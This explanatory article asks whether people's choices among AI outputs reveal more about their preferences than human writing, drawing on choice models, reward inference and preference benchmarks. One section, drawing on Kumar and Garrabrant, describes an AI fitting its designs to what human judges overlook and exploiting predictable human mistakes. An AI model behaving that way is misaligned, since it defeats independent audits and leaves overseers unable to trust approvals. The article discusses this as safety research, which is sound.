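# Does choosing among AI outputs reveal more about people than human writing already does?

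## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

People who use AI to write, draw or design keep some of its output and discard the rest. Much of what they keep ends up in public, and developers collect public text and images to train the next AI systems. Those systems therefore learn from things people made themselves and from AI outputs that people selected, and both carry traces of what people want. Whether the selected outputs reveal more about human goals than human writing already does is disputed. The answer affects how much AI systems can learn about people without being deliberately taught.

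*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages that web crawlers can reach contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022.

A town needs a footbridge over a stream, so the council asks an AI system for ideas and gets four: a flat steel beam, a stone arch, a covered timber bridge and a thin deck hanging from cables. Residents vote for the covered bridge, and the town builds it. The council puts only the winning design's drawings online, where a developer's software later collects them as training data. From those drawings alone, the developer's new system can learn that residents accepted timber and a roof, but not why. They may have wanted to stay dry, disliked the other three designs, had little money, or voted for the drawing at the top of the page.

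Now suppose the residents had drawn the bridges themselves. One sketch has a bench halfway across because people fish there, and none of the machine's designs had a bench. A system trained on the sketches would learn about concerns that nobody had thought to put to a vote. But the sketches would include no cable bridges, because nobody in town can work out the tension in a cable, and the system could easily infer, wrongly, that the residents dislike them.

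A human-authored corpus is training data that people wrote or made without AI, and it would include the residents' sketches. Each of the machine's four designs is a proposal, an output that a person may accept or reject, and together they form the menu. The covered bridge is an adopted output, meaning a proposal that people kept and used or published, with or without edits. The later solver is the system that afterwards trains on data that includes the bridge. The proposal distribution is what the designing system tends to draw before anyone chooses. It matters because if nine in ten of the system's bridges have roofs, a roof on the council's website is weak evidence that anybody wanted one.

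Here, a person's preference is what they want, their ability is what they can produce unaided, and their judgment is how well they can tell which proposal serves their preference. A resident may want a bridge that does not sway but be unable to design one or to tell from a drawing that a bridge will sway.

The law also treats adopting a work and making one as different acts. According to the US Copyright Office, quoted in the National Law Review, a user who keeps revising a prompt until they like the result has not authored it, and the result reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation".

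Menus like the town's already feed training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes one from Midjourney, which makes images from text. A user types a request, gets four images and asks for a larger version of one. The dataset JourneyDB includes only the enlarged images, so a model that uses it is trained on the chosen images but not the rejected ones. Users often choose among outputs without a set menu. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts rating, editing and reposting as ways in which users pass on some outputs and not others.

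### The choice rule

To work back from a choice to a preference, a system needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one begins with a reward function, a rule r that gives each output a number for how much a person wants it. The choice rule then makes the probability of picking an option proportional to the exponential of its reward. For an option x on a menu M, in the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use:

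P(x | M) = exp(β · r(x)) / Σ exp(β · r(y)), with the sum running over every option y in M

The rationality coefficient, β, represents how reliably a person picks what they prefer. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the person picks at random when β = 0 and always takes the best option as β grows without limit. The choice rule that uses β is known as Luce's rule in economics and psychology, and often as Boltzmann choice in AI research. Statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley-Terry model.

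If the menu holds only the covered bridge and the steel beam, β is 1, and the covered bridge has a reward 1.1 higher, the odds that residents pick it are about 3 to 1, because the exponential of 1.1 is about 3. They therefore pick their favourite with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The other 25% of the time, the town builds the bridge it likes less, and the website shows that bridge. With β at 2, the odds rise to about 9 to 1 and the favourite is chosen 90% of the time. If β is 1 but the menu also includes two more designs that residents like exactly as much as the beam, the favourite's share falls to 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50%.

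That last result exposes a weakness in the rule, which keeps the odds between two options the same whatever else is on the menu. If the three rivals are almost the same beam bridge, though, a resident will probably treat them as one option and still take the covered bridge about three times in four. Image generators often return several variations on one idea, so this problem arises when the rule is applied to real menus. The formula also treats r as fixed, whereas Wei and colleagues let each round of exposure move a user's preference towards the average of what the system produces.

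Jeon and colleagues apply the same rule to behaviour that does not look like choosing. Someone who demonstrates a task has in effect picked one option out of everything they could have demonstrated. By that reasoning, a resident who sketches a bridge has chosen it from all the bridges they could have sketched. Nobody ever sees that set, whereas the council could have written down a menu, even if it did not. An observer has to guess which bridges the resident could have sketched, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong conclusion about the reward, as with the missing cable bridges.

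### Why anyone would want a system to know less

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that knowing more about people is simply an advantage in a machine meant to serve them. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can reason as well as people across many fields. It raises concerns about human models, meaning knowledge inside an AI system of how people think, judge or choose. It distinguishes what people would want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate it, such as giving approval after a limited look. A human model captures these procedures, which are prone to error.

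In their example, operators want an AGI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They are not certain it is safe, so they run it in a sealed test environment, first on data from an invented city and then on stranger invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think an important factor in whether to go ahead with the real city is whether the system has a human model. If it doesn't, the fact that a design looks good is fairly strong evidence that it is good. A system that does have one may have fitted its design to the judges, whose opinion is the only test available.

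An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a system produces 50 sound designs and 50 flawed ones, and the judges pass every sound design and a tenth of the flawed ones. Of the 55 designs that pass, 50 are sound, or about 91%. Now suppose the system has information about what the judges overlook, and 40 of its 50 flawed designs get past them. Of the 90 that pass, 50 are sound, or about 56%. The judges are no worse than before, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is sound. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits and compare it to a pupil who has studied past exam papers instead of the subject.

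Their other main argument is that if a bug leaves a system pursuing the wrong objective, it is better for that objective to be something abstract, like solving puzzles, than something close to human preferences with the sign reversed. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to mark lowest. Manipulation is another worry, because a system that can predict which mistakes people make has most of what it needs to exploit them.

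Garrabrant later debated the point with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and the transcript was published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Garrabrant argued that people who inspect a system's internals might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans, but he had little hope that they could tell honest modelling of humans from manipulative modelling. Shah agreed that the two are close, but objected that avoiding human models also rules out human oversight of how a system reasons, since the system will learn about its overseers from their feedback. He thought oversight was the more promising route to safety. He also held that a system's task matters more than the source of its feedback, so a system for physics would learn little about people even if people supervised it. Garrabrant gave only a small probability that systems without human models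 could be enough to secure a good future. Most of these points leave the audit argument intact, because it requires only fallible judges and a system that has learned where they fail.

Keeping a system ignorant of humans is difficult. A transit system is for human passengers, so the task itself brings in facts about humans, and Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Christiano (2021) similarly notes in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* that human artifacts reveal something about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He was also uneasy about any safety method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system.

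Adopted outputs may be a leak of this kind. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that when operators reject a strange design and repair the system that made it, they push the whole process towards designs that get past their checks. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges. A town that rejects three bridge designs and publishes the fourth applies the same pressure, and a later solver that trains on many such designs receives the results of many human audits. That could matter a good deal to proposals for domain-restricted systems, which would train only on a technical subject, without data about people.

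### The case on each side

One view is that choosing among AI outputs gives no new kind of evidence about people, because people have always chosen what goes into a corpus. Writers discard drafts, editors turn down manuscripts, and towns keep the plans of bridges they built and lose the rest. A letter records a decision by its writer at nearly every word, while accepting a proposal can be a single decision. The proposals also come from systems that learned mostly from human work. A machine's covered bridge looks like something people would want largely because people had already drawn such bridges, so the only new information is which proposals people accept. On this view, a later solver with access to human writing gains little from adopted outputs, and one without it could learn much the same things from any collection of human artifacts.

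The opposing view is that the cable bridges may be missing because residents couldn't design them, even if they wanted them. What people make depends on both what they want and what they can do, and a reader of their work often cannot separate the two. A resident who could never design a cable bridge can still choose one from a menu. The choice also adds information that the machine's output lacked. In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, Gwern argues that a random output of an old language model may be useless to a new one, but could be useful if a person picked it out of 1,024 samples, even though that choice adds fewer than ten bits of information. A comment that points out a mistake can be especially valuable. But Gwern is writing about training data in general, and a person's choice of sample reveals their goals only if we have some account of why they chose it.

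### Three meanings of "reveals more"

The two sides can misunderstand each other because "more" may mean more information in total, more per item, or more that the later solver did not already know.

Human-authored material is still far more plentiful overall, but its lead is shrinking. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contain AI text. That figure includes pages whose text nobody chose from a set of options, so adopted outputs make up a smaller share. The share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share is highest, at 27.5%, among the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organisations.

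Item by item, the comparison is between one piece of human writing and one choice among AI outputs. Jeon and colleagues give an example in which a demonstration, which is comparable to writing, reveals more than a choice. A robot must cross a room with a rug in it, and it does not know whether its owner cares about the rug, about dirt or about reaching the far side. If the owner compares two paths that both reach the far side, the robot learns to avoid the rug but learns nothing about the destination. If the owner demonstrates a path, the robot can rule out at once that the rug is good to walk on, that dirtying it is good, and that the destination is bad. This works only if the owner could have demonstrated any of the alternatives. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* includes a case in which a robot that wrongly assumes its owner demonstrates rationally infers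 the reward poorly.

How much a solver learns from a choice depends on what it has already seen. Suppose a rainy town chose a covered bridge over an open one, and the solver is weighing two hypotheses, that residents of rainy towns favour a roof at odds of 3 to 1 or that they do not care. The choice had a probability of 75% under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second. A solver that began with even odds between the hypotheses should now put 60% on the first. A solver that was already 99% sure of the first, having read a century of complaints about the rain in local newspapers, should move to about 99.3%.

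## What do human-written corpora already reveal about people?

Some people think the AI outputs that people adopt add little to what human writing already reveals. They argue that human-written corpora were full of human choices before any AI offered people options, and that systems trained on those corpora learn a good deal about what people want. On this view, real AI systems are mostly in the position of a solver that has read a century of complaints about the rain and so learns almost nothing when the town votes for a covered bridge.

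### People have always selected text

Most of what people write never reaches a training set. Writers, editors and readers filter out much of it, and developers then select from what remains.

OpenAI relied on Reddit users to help select the training data for GPT-2, which it released in 2019. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that the big public web crawls contained many unintelligible documents, and that sorting a crawl by hand would have been too expensive. They instead collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), which they took as a sign that other users had found the page interesting, educational or just funny. The resulting dataset, WebText, had 45 million links. The version they trained on left out Wikipedia, duplicates and anything newer than 2017, and had about 8 million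 documents. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, which documents a public rebuild of the dataset, calls Reddit "decentralized curation by design".

Three karma is a low threshold. A Reddit post starts with one point from its poster, so two more upvotes can be enough. Still, somebody thought each page worth publishing, somebody thought it worth linking to, and a few other people agreed.

WebText, the dataset used to train GPT-2, already recorded human selection without the reasons for it. It included web pages whose links received at least 3 karma on Reddit and left out those that fell short. It didn't record whether voters had learned from a page or laughed at it. The AI outputs people adopt may likewise show what they selected without showing why.

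Models often select the text for newer datasets. For FineWeb-Edu, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, a version of Meta's Llama 3 scored about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers trained a small classifier to imitate those scores, ran it over a much larger collection and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which removed about 92% of the text. People wrote the scoring instructions, but nobody voted on any page. The filter therefore reflects a model's estimate of what a person would call educational, including any errors in that estimate.

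Votes on replies are closer to a choice among alternatives. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 pairs of replies to questions on Reddit, in 18 subject areas that include cooking and legal advice. Early replies tend to collect more votes because more readers see them. The dataset therefore includes a pair only if the later reply has the higher score, which suggests that readers preferred it despite its late start. It also keeps the lower-scoring reply, which WebText does not.

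These votes weaken the opposing argument, which relies on the idea that people's own work mixes what they want with what they can do. A reader who has never managed to cook a soufflé can still vote for the reply that explains why soufflés collapse. So human text with votes attached already separates what people want from what they can do to some extent, although readers can only vote for replies that somebody on the forum was able to write.

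### Preferences in the state of the world

People also arrange the physical world to suit themselves, so a room can reveal preferences that its owner never put into words. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and she would probably have knocked the vase over by now if she didn't care about it. Since the vase is unbroken, the robot can infer that she wants it intact.

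If a careless person had a 20% chance of breaking the vase on any given day, the vase would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of surviving ten days. With a careful person, it would almost certainly survive. A robot that started with even odds and found the vase intact after ten days should therefore be about 90% sure that Alice is careful.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for many preferences at once. It gives Alice a reward function that adds up weighted features of the room, such as the number of broken vases, and it assumes that she acts according to a version of the choice rule. For any set of weights θ, it can then work out how probable the room's present state s₀ is:

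P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ), with the sum running over every course of action τ that ends in s₀

The algorithm looks for the weights that make this probability largest. It did well in small simulated worlds. When the robot saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees, it began harvesting apples without any instructions. In another world, it saw a toy train running and one battery gone, and it learned to keep the train powered. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because someone who wants to get rid of batteries behaves nearly the same way as someone who wants the train to run.

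Shah and colleagues gave the robot a complete model of how its world works and a hand-written list of features that might matter. Without that model, the robot could hardly distinguish what Alice had caused from what would have happened anyway.

Even with that help, the method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would take. She would have left it intact whether she cared about it or not, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase on its way to the door. In the invented example, if a careless person had only a 0.1% chance of hitting the vase each day, the robot's estimate that the person was careful would still be about 50% after the vase had survived ten days.

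Human text probably has the same gap, because people write about things that have gone wrong or that they fear might. Residents who have only ever had stone and timber bridges have no reason to write that they would hate a bridge that hums in the wind. If a machine proposed one, their refusal could be the first evidence of a preference they would have had all along. A reaction to something new is stronger evidence of such preferences than the world as people have left it or the text they have written about it.

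### A reward function from predicting text

Radford and colleagues hoped that GPT-2 would learn tasks such as translation from examples that happen to occur in ordinary writing. One of their examples quotes a man called Burr, who hates the word "perfume" and finds it somewhat better in French. A model that learns to predict such sentences learns some French, and also something about what people like and dislike.

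*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a mathematical form. Language models begin with next-token training, in which they learn to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Li and colleagues show that a model trained this way already contains a reward function, even if nobody has rated its output.

The derivation treats a writer as someone who makes a choice at every token, with the whole vocabulary as the options. In place of a plain reward, the choice rule uses a quantity Q, which counts both how good a token is now and how good the text after it can be. With s for the text so far and a for the next token:

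P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b) / α), with the sum running over every token b

Here α is the inverse of the rationality coefficient β, so a larger α means a less reliable writer. We can infer what the writer wants by finding the Q that makes the text they wrote as probable as possible. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. A language model uses the same formula to turn its scores, called logits, into predictions, and next-token training adjusts those logits to make the training text as probable as possible. Both procedures solve the same problem, so the model's logits can serve as Q.

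One more step leads from Q to a reward. Let V(s) be the value of having reached the text s, which equals α times the logarithm of the sum in the formula above. The reward for a token is then its Q minus the value of the text that results from adding it, s′. Since Q(s, a) equals α log P(a | s) + V(s), the reward is:

r(s, a) = α log P(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When these rewards are added up over a whole reply, the V terms cancel except for the first, which depends only on the prompt:

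r(reply) = α log P(reply | prompt) + V(prompt)

So of two replies to the same prompt, the one the model is more likely to write has the higher reward. If α is 1 and one reply is ten times as probable as the other, its reward is higher by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. If β is also 1, the choice rule predicts that a person would prefer the more probable reply at odds of 10 to 1.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already made a similar connection in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where they extracted rewards from models that learn by imitation.

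The derivation is mathematically sound, but it treats what people often write as what they want. It assumes that a writer could have chosen any token at any point, so whatever people rarely write must be something they value little. It would be the same mistake to conclude from the missing cable bridges that people did not want them. The derivation's "writer" also combines everyone in the corpus, including novelists and spammers.

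Li and colleagues acknowledge that many different rewards would produce the same writing, so even perfect knowledge of how people write would not be enough to identify the true one. Their guarantee therefore covers only comparisons between two replies. It limits the error in the predicted preference to αHε/2, where H is the length of the replies in tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any log-probability. If α is 1, the replies are 200 tokens long and ε is 0.01, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability can be off by more than 1.

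The reward does better in practice than that worst case suggests. Li and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. The reward picked the better reply 70.2% of the time on average. The best of four reward models, which developers train specifically to score replies as people would, managed 70.1%. The reward did well on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%), but only slightly better than chance on maths (56.7%) and code (53.2%). In maths and code the better reply is the correct one, so those pairs test technical skill more than knowledge of people.

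The same model could also imitate different groups, so it had evidently learned more than one average taste. When prompted to judge as an academic would, it matched the preferences in a set of academic examples 77% of the time. With a prompt about entertainment, it matched those same examples only 30% of the time but matched entertainment examples 72% of the time.

It is unclear how much of this came from human text. Li and colleagues ran these tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained on preference data after next-token training, so the model's probabilities reflect raters' preferences as well as human writing. In a separate experiment, they trained a maths model on its own reward, and its average score on five maths tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. That model had not gone through the same chat training, but maths scores are weak evidence about preferences.

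### Values that survive preference training

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

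Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of Llama and Gemma models that had only been pretrained. They also treated the gap between two models' log-probabilities as a reward, much as Li and colleagues do with a single model. When they subtracted a Gemma model's log-probabilities from a Llama model's, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the difference tended to grow with model size.

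To test whether human choices could remove these leanings, they trained their own pairs of reward models with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then held steady. Across runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome most of the difference. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after roughly that many comparisons. Another team's models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, but that team's training method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

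This supports the first view in one respect, because pretraining leaves a model with values that training on tens of thousands of explicit choices does not erase. But a model can favour the word "love" without having learned what anyone loves. Models that different companies trained on vast amounts of human text also differ more than we would expect if that text simply revealed what people value. Some of the difference must come from which text each company selected or how it trained on it.

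Models can also infer personal details from a person's writing. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich used GPT-4 to infer details such as age, income and location from the comments of 520 Reddit users. Its top answer was right about 85% of the time, measured against labels that human readers had assigned. People can reveal these details without stating them. For example, someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably drives in Melbourne. Such clues are in the person's own wording, and AI rewriting can remove them.

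Knowing that someone is 45 and lives in Melbourne only narrows down what they want. Alexandre's *Agentic Taste Modeling* describes a benchmark in which AI agents go beyond such details and use a person's Twitter archive to predict what that person would endorse.

### Choices that models fail to predict

If human text already covered what people want, models trained on so much of it should be good at predicting what people choose. Research proposals are a demanding test because a new proposal has no reviews or votes that could be in the training data.

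*TASTE*, published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, is such a test, using proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one at least two points above the other. A model has to predict which one the researcher preferred. Anthropic explains in its post on the benchmark that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth because nobody has an answer key for good research ideas.

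The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would be right 77% of the time. The benchmark is small, so by a binomial calculation the model's true rate could be anywhere between about 50% and 70%. No other model they tested did clearly better than guessing.

The reasons for the failures matter because a model may have learned what researchers like and still answer badly. Some models' answers changed considerably when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. Models also often gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although their instructions, like the researchers', said not to focus on this. For 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the prompt omitted the question. The training that turns a language model into an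 assistant could easily make it focus too much on whatever the prompt asks. If so, the human text may have contained the relevant knowledge, and later training made it harder for the model to use.

Giving models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some models and harmed others. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

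Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, 21% to different weightings of importance, novelty and tractability, and 17% to somebody misreading a proposal. Of these, only the different weightings are clearly a matter of preference rather than judgment. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before discussion, or about six minutes per proposal.

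A much larger study found a similar weakness. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 AI systems propose hypotheses about problems that scientists had posed in recent preprints. They then asked each preprint's author to rate five of the hypotheses on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt the idea. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

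AI judges matched these ratings poorly. Bao and colleagues prompted three judges with the scientists' own rubric, and none reached a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any quality, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The team also tested judges on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. Even the best ready-made reward model picked the higher-rated hypothesis only 49% to 55% of the time, depending on the quality.

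Bao and colleagues then trained the model Qwen3-14B on the scientists' ratings, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model. On new pairs in biology, the trained model's accuracy reached 69% for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. They found that conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better about 61% of the time, which is a rough guide to how much agreement is possible.

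This is a more serious problem for the first view than *TASTE* is. The ready-made judges performed near chance, even though they had been trained on enormous amounts of human writing and some had also been trained on human preferences about other things. A fairly small model did much better after training on people's reactions to machine proposals.

The model may have learned something new about scientists from the ratings, or it may only have learned how to apply what it had already read. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. For example, scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, but earlier work had found the same tendency in their citations, so a model could in principle have learned it from published papers. Some AI judges also gave almost everything a score just above the middle of the scale, which makes them look worse when they have to pick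 a winner. A scientist's scores for five hypotheses are also a much richer record than the one idea the scientist eventually publishes, which is usually all a later solver would see.

Smaller studies have produced both kinds of result. Models did poorly on *TastyBench* (2025), which tested whether they could predict which papers would gather citations fastest. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), however, an AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time about which of two research reports was better, while the experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. That test used just ten pairs of reports and 50 participants recruited online. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that AI judges matched two annotators on 77% of comparisons of likely impact and 72% of comparisons of originality, with about 60 comparisons for each.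 Each comparison was between a model's proposal and a reference proposal, so the difference may have been easier to see than in *TASTE*, where one system wrote both.

### Which preferences does text cover?

Models do best on matters that people have praised, complained about and argued over in public for decades. These include whether a reply is clear, polite or dangerous, and the reward that Li and colleagues extracted was most accurate on chat and safety. But people have written almost nothing about whether one four-month project on monitoring AI agents is better than another that a machine devised last week. Human writing also covers local and private wishes poorly. If people in one town want a bench on their bridge, a later solver won't learn this unless somebody there mentions or draws it.

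This difference is hard to measure precisely because most of the models in these tests had received some form of preference training. That training could explain part of their success on chat and part of their failure on research proposals. A cleaner experiment would take a model straight from pretraining, measure how well it predicts people's choices, and measure again after adding adopted outputs to its training data. Christian and colleagues examined models straight from pretraining, but they compared the models with each other, not with people's choices.

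What people choose to publish can also hide what they think. Bao and colleagues found that all 26 AI systems they tested proposed null hypotheses, which predict that one thing has no effect on another, less often than human scientists did. They think the simplest explanation is that scientists seldom publish null results, so models rarely encounter them in training. They analyzed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that about 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no null claim. A model trained on those papers learns what scientists publish, which is a poor guide to the questions they think are worth asking.

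## Does choosing among machine proposals separate what people want from what they can do?

Published papers reflect both what scientists wanted to know and what they managed to show. People who think the AI outputs we adopt reveal something extra expect anything people make to mix desire with ability in this way, but they expect choices among machine proposals to avoid that mixture.

### Why behaviour does not settle preferences

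Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem in its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which covers everything that turns wanting into doing, including skill, habits, biases and mistakes. Together these produce a policy π, a full account of what the person does in each situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

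Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π will match that behaviour whatever the reward is. Observing the person for longer does not solve this, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows perfectly what the person would do.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because absurd explanations can be among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both what people want and how they act on it. Suppose a town's residents only ever draw beam bridges. Among the simplest explanations are that they want nothing and draw beams regardless, that they want exactly what they draw and never make a mistake, and that they hate what they draw and always do the opposite of what they want. A sensible explanation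 needs a longer program because it has to specify how strong each human failing is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. Anchoring seems to affect people more with chocolate than with wine, and a full explanation would have to include that difference.

Even if the observer found the sensible explanation, the opposite explanation would fit the behavior equally well. Someone who is fairly good at getting what they want behaves the same as someone who wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it. The second description is barely longer, since it only adds two minus signs.

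Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or how rational they are. Observation alone cannot supply these. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree. For example, few of us think that a person who fails an exam wanted to fail.

Choosing from a menu is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too. Any voting record could have come from a town whose residents vote for the design they like least. But a menu changes the assumption an observer has to make. Inferring preferences from sketches requires assuming that residents can draw what they want, which is false for most people and most bridges. With votes, the observer assumes instead that residents tend to pick what they prefer from the options offered. This assumption can also fail, but it is much more plausible.

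### Beams and arches

Suppose 90% of the bridges a town's residents draw are beam bridges and 10% are arches. The residents may prefer beams, or they may prefer arches but most of them cannot draw one.

Suppose that residents who can't draw an arch draw a beam, and that those who can draw either type follow the choice rule, with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the type they prefer. Each explanation then matches the sketches at a different level of skill.

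| | If residents prefer beams | If residents prefer arches |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who can draw an arch | 40% | about 13% |
| Share of those residents who draw one | 25% | 75% |
| Arches among all sketches | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of choosing an arch over a beam from a menu | 25% | 75% |

Both explanations predict the sketches equally well, so a thousand more sketches in the same proportions would not favour either. Many other explanations also fit, because if residents who could draw both would choose an arch at least 10% of the time, some level of drawing skill would bring the share of arches in the sketches down to 10%.

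Now an AI system draws one beam bridge and one arch, equally well, and the residents choose. Over eight such choices they pick the arch six times. If they prefer arches, each arch had a probability of 3/4 and each beam 1/4. If they prefer beams, the probabilities are the other way round. The evidence therefore favours a preference for arches by

(3/4)⁶ (1/4)² / [(1/4)⁶ (3/4)²] = 3⁴ = 81 to 1

An observer who started at even odds should now be almost 99% sure that the residents prefer arches, and one who started at 10 to 1 against should now put the odds at about 8 to 1 in favour.

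The figure of 81 depends on the assumed strength of preference. With odds of 3 to 2 instead of 3 to 1, the same eight choices favour arches by only about 5 to 1. The calculation also treats the choices as independent, so the evidence would be weaker if the eight neighbours had copied one another. Finally, it assumes the observer knows that each menu offered one of each.

Someone who thinks human writing is enough could fairly reply that the sketches are ambiguous only because the observer doesn't know how many residents can draw an arch. If a survey found that 13% could, the observer could work out that about three quarters of them had chosen to. A letter to the local newspaper from a resident who wished for an arch would also help. Large collections of human text contain a lot of evidence about what people find difficult, so a system trained on them would be better able to separate what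 people want from what they can do than an observer who had only the sketches.

The reply is weaker for things that nobody can make, such as the missing cable bridges. Even a perfect survey of drawing skills would not show whether residents want a cable bridge. They could write that they want one, but only if somebody had thought of it.

### Which options did the person have?

Jeon and colleagues treat all human feedback as a choice, in a framework they call reward-rational choice. To interpret a choice, a system needs the set of options and a link from each option to its result, which Jeon and colleagues call a grounding function.

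In a comparison, the options are on the screen, and each one is its own result. The options and results are harder to identify in other kinds of feedback. When someone switches off a robot, for example, their options were to press the button or leave it alone. If they press it, the result is what the robot had done so far and then no further action. If they leave it alone, the robot does what it was about to do. The robot can then infer from being switched off that the person thought stopping was better than its plan.

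A system learning from a demonstration has to guess what options the person had, as it does with the residents' sketches. Jeon and colleagues see an advantage in this as well as a risk, because people can search a range of possibilities that nobody could list for them. That is how a resident came to draw a bench. But a wrong guess can reverse the apparent preference. Suppose an observer assumes that every resident of the beam-and-arch town can draw both kinds of bridge. With β at 1, the observer would infer from the 9 to 1 ratio of beams to arches that beams have a reward 2.2 higher. If most residents can't draw arches, the truth could be that arches have a reward 1.1 higher.

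### When comparisons teach more than demonstrations

Researchers have tested the general claim by using demonstrations to represent what people make and comparisons to represent what they choose. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues simulated people teaching a robot which coloured squares to cross on a grid. They calculated how much the robot could expect to learn from the best available request for a demonstration and from the best available request for a comparison.

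Demonstrations taught the robot more when the simulated people acted well, but comparisons taught it more when they acted poorly, even though the people were no better at comparing than at demonstrating. Someone who acts almost at random could take any of a huge number of routes, most of which reveal little about the reward. A comparison offers only two options, and the robot can choose them to differ in the respect it is unsure about.

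In real life, people are often better at choosing than at making, which should further favor comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers made demonstrating hard by making the controls slippery. The participants' comparisons were close to the best possible, while the robot learned better from their demonstrations once it had estimated how unreliable those demonstrations were. The study supports the idea that comparisons stay reliable when making something is hard, but it can't show how often that happens because the researchers built in the difficulty.

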